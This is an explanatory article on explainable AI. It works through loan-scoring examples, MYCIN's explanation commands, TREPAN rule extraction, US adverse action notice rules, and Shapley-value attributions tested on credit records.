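# Explainable AI: why different fields demand interpretable models, and what was built to meet each demand

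## What makes a model opaque, and what would it take to interpret it?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the workings and outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer has tuned to fit a set of examples. Many of these models predict well but are opaque, or black boxes, which means that their owners can compute an output for any input but cannot work out the reasons for it from the model's parts. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. An explanation is a particular account of a model or an output, given to a particular person.

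Research on explainable AI grew alongside deep learning, the use of large neural networks. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) found more than three times as many papers on the subject in 2020 as in 2010. Researchers still define its main terms differently, and lawyers use some of them in yet other ways.

### A scorecard that anyone can read

Suppose a bank decides on loans with the following rule, where income is in thousands of euros a year:

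score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 1.2 − 1.0 − 1 = −0.8, so the bank refuses.

The formula also shows what would have changed the decision. A missed payment lowers the score by 0.5 points, as much as 12,500 euros of income raises it. The same applicant would get the loan with an income of 50,000 euros, or with no missed payments. Linear models like this one are usually called readable because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate what its input contributes, as the benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its scores with logistic regression, which turns a similar weighted sum into a probability. Its technical report gives interpretability as a reason for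 the choice, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

Lipton describes two things a reader might be able to do with such a model. One is to simulate it by working through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The other is to decompose it into inputs, weights and calculations that each have an intuitive meaning. The scorecard allows both because it is small and has plain inputs, but not all linear models are like this. Nobody can simulate a scorecard with ten thousand inputs, and knowing the weight on an input doesn't help much if that input is the product of elaborate preprocessing.

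Even the weights in a simple model can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably people at high risk are also more likely to get the vaccine, so without those inputs vaccination is partly a proxy for frailty. The weight shows how the model uses the vaccination input, but not how the vaccine affects a patient.

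### What a hidden layer does to the weights

A neural network puts further calculations between the inputs and the score. These intermediate calculations are its hidden units, and a row of them is a hidden layer. Here is a made-up network for the same bank, with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments)

h₂ = max(0, 0.04 × income − 0.2 × missed payments − 2)

score = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂ − 1

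The operation max(0, …), known as ReLU, replaces a negative number with zero, so each unit is either switched off or passes its sum along. For the applicant with 30,000 euros and two missed payments, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is off. The score is −0.8, the same as before. For other applicants the two models part ways:

| Income (thousand euros) | Missed payments | Scorecard | Network | What an extra 1,000 euros adds in the network |
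|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 3 | −1.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 76 | 4 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.02 |

Income has a weight of 0.04 in both hidden units, but its effect on the score is no longer always 0.04. An extra thousand euros does nothing for the applicant with three missed payments, because both units are off, and counts at half the 0.04 weight for the applicant who earns 100,000. The effect of any one weight depends on which units are on, and that depends on all the inputs together. The network is in effect a set of scorecards, one for each combination of active units. Ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations if there are enough inputs, and in a deeper network each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

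Different weights can also produce the same scores. Doubling both weights inside h₁, to 0.08 and −1.0, and halving the weight on h₁ in the final score leaves every applicant's score unchanged. So does swapping h₁ and h₂ along with their weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries and shows that larger networks inherit them from their parts. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! possible orderings for a layer of d units, and one free scaling factor per unit. Ten units therefore have 3,628,800 orderings. The free scaling depends on ReLU or a similar operation, while reordering works with any operation. Fixing a standard order and scale would remove this ambiguity, but it would not help with the patchwork, which seems to me the more serious obstacle to a reader.

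Real networks are far larger. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as an example of a really complicated model. AlexNet has 62 million parameters, and reading one per second, day and night, would take about two years. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot says it is the largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Reading all its parameters at the same rate would take about 89,000 years. The model uses only some of them at each step, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts that number at 104 billion, which would take about 3,300 years to read.

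### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

Size is only one reason a model can be opaque. In a 2016 paper that philosophers still build on, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning itself.

A model can be opaque because it is secret, because the reader lacks the training to understand it, or because it is too complex. A bank that keeps its scorecard confidential makes it opaque to applicants, though any clerk who saw the formula could apply it. Publishing the formula solves that problem, but an applicant who can't read formulas still needs to learn how or have someone explain it. Neither problem has much to do with AI, and people run into both with tax codes and insurance contracts. Complexity remains a problem even when a trained reader has the whole model. It is the only one of the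 three that is special to deep learning, although very large collections of decision trees have some of it too.

In late July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and key infrastructure from its training, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. That removed most of the secrecy, and plenty of engineers have the training to work with the files, but the model is still hard to interpret because it has trillions of weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, makes the general point that full access to a model's weights may not reveal what produced a specific output. A reader's lack of training and a model's complexity partly overlap as causes of opacity, though. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats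 opacity as a matter of both the system and its reader, and notes that people who are competent to understand each weight can still fail to understand the model because there are so many.

The training process is also hard to understand. A network usually starts from random weights, which an algorithm adjusts repeatedly to reduce the error on the training examples. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that even designers who can observe every step don't fully understand this process. They compare it with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, the updates feed back on one another, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Because networks learn through these properties, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Lipton notes that for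 linear models, by contrast, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

Stein and Raidl's argument is about how a network came to be. It leaves some hope of understanding the finished network, because a person can understand a machine without knowing the history of its design. Still, Stein and Raidl are probably right that knowing more about the learning process would help us understand the network it produces.

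### Ways of explaining a model

The bank could make its decisions understandable by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly, like the scorecard. Or it could keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The second option is attractive because, as Lipton says, the bank gives up no predictive performance.

One post-hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The scorecard would be a fairly good surrogate for the two-unit network, since they give the same decision for every applicant with three or fewer missed payments. But the scorecard would approve the applicant in the bottom row of the table, who has 76,000 euros and four missed payments, while the network refuses them, so an explanation based on the scorecard would be for a decision the bank didn't make.

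Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "Each extra thousand euros adds 0.04 points" is a correct local explanation of the network's output for the applicant with 30,000 euros and two missed payments, but it is false as a global explanation, which would describe the network's behaviour as a whole. Saliency maps are also local explanations. They are heat maps that mark the pixels of an image where a change would most affect the output, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Zhang and colleagues treat local and global as the ends of a scale, with explanations for groups of similar inputs in between.

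An outsider could find the figure of 0.04 without seeing the weights, by resubmitting the application with an income of 31,000 euros and seeing the score rise from −0.8 to −0.76. A method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic and works on any kind of model. A model-specific method uses the model's internals. Here it would establish that h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then multiply the weights along the path through h₁, 0.04 × 1. Both methods give the same answer for this applicant, but the outsider learns only about the cases they try, and might never try four missed payments with a high income.

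An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its audience, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. Suppose the bank trains a second system to write refusal letters in the style of its loan officers, and one letter gives the reason that the loan was too large for the applicant's income. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because the network that refused the loan has no input for its size. Lipton describes a similar research system in which one model chose actions and another learned to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. Such explanations can be convincing but may not match what the first model did. People also give plausible explanations that are not faithful. Lipton cites reports that admissions officers' talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

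Checking outputs catches some unfaithful explanations, but not all. Graziani and colleagues describe a common measure called fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate agrees with the original model. The scorecard has perfect fidelity on applicants with three missed payments or fewer, because it always makes the same decision as the network. Yet for the applicant who earns 100,000 euros, it gives extra income twice the value that the network does.

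### Who asks, and what they ask

Lipton argues that people want interpretability because accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. That something depends on who is asking, even when everyone is asking about the same loan model.

The refused applicant wants to know which of her figures led to the refusal, whether they are correct, and what would have to change. A local explanation may be enough if she can check it. Lipton suggests that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if its claims are falsifiable and there is a way to change the decision if they prove false. For example, she could use a bank statement to disprove the claim "You missed two payments."

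The loan officer who uses the model must instead decide whether to follow it for a particular customer. Overall accuracy doesn't settle that. Lipton points out that it also matters which cases the model gets wrong, because if it fails on applications that a person would have judged correctly, there is a reason to keep the person involved.

Engineers ask what will make the model fail and how to fix it. Zhang and colleagues say that interpretability makes failures easier to detect and trace to a cause, but doesn't in itself make a model more reliable. An economist who studies debt might instead ask what the network has learned about default that economists didn't know. Zhang and colleagues think that a network which outperforms older models must have found unknown knowledge. That claim is too strong, because the network may have found a quirk of the bank's records. Lipton advises treating what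 one reads out of a model as a hypothesis to test.

Finally, regulators, auditors and courts oversee the bank, and ask whether the model treats all applicants lawfully. They and engineers may mean different things by a transparent model. Graziani and colleagues compare the model to a car. An engineer thinks about the pistons and how they combine into an engine, while a legislator thinks about whether the driver has the information needed to start, steer and stop. In engineering, transparency means that the parts and workings of a model are known, and in EU law it means that people get meaningful information about the model's logic.

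Overseers also have to consider the bank's interests. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that complexity hinders useful disclosure less than is claimed, and that it can help decision-makers avoid accountability. A bank can disclose what it trained the model to achieve and on which data, even if nobody can trace how the weights produce a decision. An auditor could learn a good deal from that, for instance that the data included hardly any applicants under 25, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know why the bank turned her down.

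## Who first asked computer programs to explain themselves?

By the early 1970s medical researchers wanted programs that could explain their advice, and after a 1974 credit law American lenders faced a similar demand. A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the first programs to offer explanations, to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. It was an expert system, so it worked from rules its builders had collected from specialists, and it did not learn from data.

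MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the LISP code for the rule that had led MYCIN to ask its current question. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued in an essay that experts could use and improve such a program only if it could explain its reasons in terms a physician understood. The essay impressed the Stanford group, which made explanation a major part of its work over the next two years. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

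### How WHY and HOW worked

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism in a patient's blood. It looked for rules that could settle the goal and checked each rule's conditions. A condition could become a new goal with its own rules. If there were no rules for a goal, the program asked the doctor. MYCIN stored each step in a "history tree" of goals and the rules it had tried for them. It answered WHY by moving up this tree from the current question and HOW by moving down it.

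*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session that shows both commands. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). In question 15, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY.

To answer the first WHY, MYCIN finds the rule it is trying, Rule 037, and the goal above it, which is to determine the organism's category. It prints the three facts already established, then shows that if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up another level and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

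The doctor then goes down the tree, using HOW 1.3 to ask about the third fact on the printed list. MYCIN answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Next, the doctor uses HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain. That fact didn't come from a rule, so MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN's design nearly guaranteed that these explanations were faithful. Its builders wrote every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with a template for turning it into English, so the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program ran. The history tree also recorded which rules had failed and why, so a doctor could ask, for example, why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus.

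### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's builders had mostly assumed that doctors wanted explanations. In 1981 Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, reported a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not, and they were the 41% who replied out of 149. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should do, on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the mean ratings:

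| The program should… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

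Explanation ranked first of the 15. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The ratings don't quite show that, because although the physicians did not insist on perfection, the survey never made them choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better. It also measured what they expected to want from programs that most of them had probably never used. Nearly all the respondents were academics or had academic ties, so Teach and Shortliffe concede that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole country, though elsewhere they see no reason why a national survey would differ much. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so it could not settle the question.

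### Why the rules were sound

William Clancey ran into a different problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One of the rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that the rule exists because the drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN applied the rule correctly without this information, but could only repeat the rule to a student who asked why. Someone who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

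The order of MYCIN's questions was no more informative. For any goal, the program tried the rules in numerical order, which was the order in which its builders had entered them. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. That explanation is accurate, but a student who copied the order of the questions would learn nothing about diagnosis. Even the 0.8s were hard to interpret, because Clancey found that they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgment of how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

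Adding the missing reasons was hard. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. It also wasn't obvious where an explanation should stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go down to the theory of chemical bonds, and how much of it helps depends on what the listener already knows. A demonstration program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism was that the condition lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and weakens the patient's defences. Years later Clancey recalled that he had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By then he thought the printout held only the group's representations of what three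 doctors knew.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, made a similar complaint about a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If the patient had too much calcium in the blood, the program multiplied the dose by 0.75. When a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, the program answered that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. It could not add that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, because the programmer needed that reason to write the code but the code could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

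His solution was XPLAIN, a second program that wrote the adviser and recorded how it did so. People supplied a model of causes and effects, along with general principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that raises the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN searched the causal model for such conditions, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote code to check for each. When a doctor later asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could retrace those steps and give the causal chain.

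Swartout's system improved the answers a great deal, but its justifications could be no better than its causal model, which somebody had to write by hand.

### Extracting rules from neural networks

A neural network has no rules to print. Networks were accurate on many practical problems by the 1990s, but Craven (1996) called them "notoriously difficult to understand" in his doctoral thesis. Researchers responded with rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained network into rules or a decision tree. Several early methods derived the rules from the network's weights. They assumed that every hidden unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch, and they typically produced too many rules for anyone to read.

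Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took another route with an algorithm called TREPAN. It ignores the weights and puts cases to the network to see how it classifies them. From the answers TREPAN builds a decision tree, a series of tests that sends each case down one branch or another until it reaches a class. The tree is a global surrogate, and the method is model-agnostic. It works as follows:

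1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's answers, because the aim is to copy the network, mistakes included.
2. It starts with a single node that holds all the examples, and repeatedly expands the node where the tree has most to gain. The measure is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
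3. If a node has too few examples, TREPAN invents more. It draws a random value for each input, following how often the values occur in the training data, and keeps to the conditions that lead to the node. The network classifies the new cases. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for each choice of test.
4. It picks the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding others. The result may be an "m-of-n" test. For a loan this could be whether at least two of three things are true: a low income, a missed payment, and less than a year in the job.
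5. A branch ends when TREPAN is confident that nearly all cases there get the same answer from the network. In the experiments that meant less than a 5% chance that the commonest answer covered under 95% of cases. The whole tree could have at most 15 tests.

The third step is the main advantage over ordinary tree-growing algorithms, which have fewer and fewer examples to work with as the tree gets deeper. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with one of these, C4.5, on four problems. The figures are percentages of test cases:

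| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 10 on average and C4.5 used 155.

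The trees are less convincing as explanations of the networks. For promoters, the tree disagreed with the network on about one case in seven. TREPAN also draws the value of each input feature separately, so it may query the network about combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and use part of the tree to cover them. Craven and Shavlik judged how comprehensible the trees were by counting tests and symbols, without asking anyone to read them. The networks were also small, with at most 40 hidden units. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) lists the complexity of the trees needed for deep networks as a drawback of the approach.

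One simpler option was to use the tree instead of the network. Accuracy would have fallen by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points, but the tree would have been a faithful account of every decision.

### Breiman's case for accuracy

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought that his colleagues gave up accuracy far too readily. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divided the users of statistics into two cultures. Data modellers assume that the data come from a fairly simple process, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. They estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

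Breiman's main objection was that conclusions from a data model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model fits badly. He describes a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The researchers fitted a linear model of salary with gender and 25 other variables and found a statistically significant weight on gender, which people accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. In Breiman's view, the researchers had concentrated on the model and neglected the problem, including whether the data could answer the question. Checking the fit often doesn't help. In a simulation with seven inputs, he found that standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Several models can also pass the same tests yet give different pictures of how the inputs matter.

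Breiman therefore wanted to judge models by their predictions. He saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, but argued that an accurate algorithmic model could give more reliable information about the data than a simple one, even if nobody could read it directly. This is a serious challenge to anyone who prefers a model just because it is readable, since a clear account of the wrong relationship is of little use. But accurate models can also be readable. In one of Breiman's own consulting projects, a decision tree, which he counts as an algorithmic model, detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses Breiman's point about rival models to argue against the supposed conflict between simplicity and accuracy. If many different models predict equally well, a simple one may be among them.

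### From 2012 to 2018

Once large neural networks began to outperform other methods, practitioners mostly chose accuracy over interpretability. The networks' success led people to use opaque models for more tasks. A wider public began to demand explanations, both because the networks made strange errors and because of disputes over software that judged people.

- **2012:** AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Dao and Lee date the rapid growth of research on interpreting neural networks from its release.
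- **2013:** Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it.
- **May 2016:** The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the errors of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend.
- **August 2016:** DARPA, the research agency of the US military, announced a programme to fund explainable AI.
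- **2017:** Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, like Lipton, traced the demand for interpretability to what a model's objective leaves out, such as safety or fairness.
- **May 2018:** The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, took effect, with provisions on automated decisions that some readers took to include a right to an explanation.

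## What must a lender tell an applicant it refuses?

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination against women, and later extended it to race, age and other characteristics. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Lawyers call a notice of refusal an adverse action notice.

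*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) says such notices are meant to prevent discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports, and teach them about managing their finances. A vague notice would serve none of these aims. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to a passage of the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

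According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal factor, even one whose connection to repaying a loan isn't clear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

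So the law requires a faithful local explanation, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can simply list "length of residence" as a reason, and the applicant may have to guess whether she moved too recently and how long she would have to stay at one address.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

The comments on Regulation B describe two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons, though the regulation doesn't prescribe one. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or those on which she scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

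In the earlier example, the bank's scorecard added 0.04 points per thousand euros of income and subtracted 0.5 per missed payment, and the refused applicant earned 30,000 euros and had missed two payments. Suppose that people who only just pass earn 40,000 euros on average and have missed one payment, while applicants as a whole earn 50,000 and have missed 1.2.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
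|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Her main problem is missed payments under the first comparison and income under the second. The lender would probably list both if there were only two factors, but if there were forty, the choice of comparison could decide which four the lender tells her about.

The lender then translates the factors into reason codes, standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often group related inputs at this stage and that broad phrases help them avoid revealing how they assess risk.

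All this depends on each factor having its own points. In the two-unit network from the same example, the effect of income depends on the number of missed payments, so income has no separate score to compare with an average. A lender that uses such a model needs another way to divide the result among the inputs.

### Shapley values

The usual answer comes from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who else is there. To explain a model, the inputs are treated as the members and the output as the earnings. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned this idea into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is both a family of feature-attribution methods and a popular software package.

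Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of approval from her low income and high debt. The model's average estimate over all applicants is 0.70. The software estimates her chance from her income alone by keeping her real income, filling in debts from other applicants, and averaging the model's outputs.

| What the software knows about her | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
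| Low income only | 0.50 |
| High debt only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If the software receives her income first, the chance falls from 0.70 to 0.50, a change of −0.20. If it receives her debt first, adding her income then lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.20, a change of −0.40. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two changes, −0.30. The changes for debt are −0.10 and −0.30, so its Shapley value is −0.20.

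With more inputs, one averages over every possible order. The general formula for input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average output when the software has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such sets. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in average output when i is added to S.

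Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average. Here −0.30 and −0.20 make −0.50, which is 0.20 − 0.70.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always make the same difference get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

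For a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average, provided the software fills in each missing input independently of the others. This is the shortfall in the scorecard table with its sign reversed. SHAP therefore extends to complex models a calculation that American lenders already used.

Exact Shapley values can take too long to calculate when a model has many inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible subsets, 44 have about 17.6 trillion, and 652 have a number with 197 digits. Each subset also needs an average over many filled-in cases. One shortcut is to sample orders at random and accept some error. Another, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weights are chosen so that the regression would give the exact Shapley values if it covered every subset. For models made of decision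 trees, Tree SHAP uses the branches to calculate exact values in a manageable time, for a particular way of filling in the missing inputs.

That last qualification matters because the four properties don't determine how to fill in inputs the software treats as unknown. Suppose a model uses income but ignores length of residence, and long-term residents tend to earn more. If the software fills in incomes only from people with the applicant's length of residence, then length of residence will shift the average, and the software will attribute part of the refusal to it. A lender that listed it on the notice would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. Filling in each value independently avoids this but can produce implausible applicants, a weakness SHAP then shares with TREPAN.

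### Which reason is the main one?

The attributions also depend on whose values replace the missing ones. Suppose the lender takes these values only from approved applicants instead of from all applicants. The average chance for approved applicants is 0.90. With the applicant's low income and their debts, the chance is 0.80, and with her high debt and their incomes, it is 0.60. With both her real values, it is still 0.20.

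| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Approved applicants | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.70 |

The main reason is now debt, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why her chance is lower than a typical applicant's, and the other why it is lower than that of people who got the loan.

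A refused applicant presumably has the second question in mind. But many approved applicants may have passed easily, so comparing her with them can pick out something she didn't need to improve. Comparing her with people who only just passed is probably a better way to find what was missing. The comments on Regulation B allow that comparison for scorecards, but they also allow comparison with the average of all applicants, so a lender has some freedom to choose which reason comes first.

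Even with a well-chosen comparison, an explanation can omit the most informative part of the answer. Compared with all applicants, low income alone lowers the chance of approval by 0.20 and high debt alone by 0.10. Together they lower it by 0.50, so 0.20 of the fall comes from the combination. The Shapley formula splits that part equally between the two inputs. It would be more informative to say that low income and high debt together lower the chance far more than either does alone, which a ranked list of factors can't show.

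### Testing the tools on real credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested whether the tools work on realistic models in a study for FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase. They used the records of just over 600,000 Americans who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, and trained four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A larger network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, used 652 inputs and predicted default better than the first two.

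The researchers then selected 3,000 people to whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. For each person and model, each tool had to produce a list of four inputs that drove the prediction. Five of the seven companies in the wider study supplied these lists, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools. Six of the nine entries used SHAP and three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near a single case.

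Nobody knew the true reasons for the predictions, so the researchers tested fidelity indirectly. They looked for applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four inputs. If the model would accept many of them, something outside the list must have mattered. They also changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They used four randomly chosen inputs as a benchmark. The SHAP column below covers only the four entries that ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk.

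| Model | Measure | SHAP | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | Lookalikes accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models | Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Complex models | Refused people who would then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Lookalikes accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
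| Logistic regression | Refused people who would then pass | 9% | 16% | 2% |

SHAP was clearly better on the complex models, where LIME's lists were not much better than random ones. LIME did better than SHAP on the logistic regression when the researchers changed the inputs, which makes sense because LIME relies on a linear approximation.

The other two SHAP entries ranked inputs by the absolute size of their attributions. They did worse on the complex models, which accepted up to 24% of the lookalikes, probably because a ranking by absolute size can include things that counted in the applicant's favour. A lender using such a list might tell someone with an excellent repayment record that her record was a reason for refusal. Two of the three LIME entries also used absolute sizes, so the ranking may explain part of LIME's poor results. It can't explain the whole gap, because even the best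 LIME entry had 20% of lookalikes accepted, against 6% for the worst of the four SHAP entries in the table.

The tools often disagreed about which inputs to name. For the logistic regression, two of the four better SHAP entries shared an average of 2.4 of their four inputs. For the complex models they shared 1.8, and two LIME entries shared only 0.3. Some of the disagreement is over details, since one tool may name 30-day mortgage arrears and another 60-day arrears. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 kinds of information, the SHAP figure for complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they sorted by type of loan, but with only four categories, much of the agreement could be chance. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement among the good tools disappears after accounting for groups and correlations. That seems generous for the 14 kinds of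 information, because the tools still disagreed on nearly half of the reasons.

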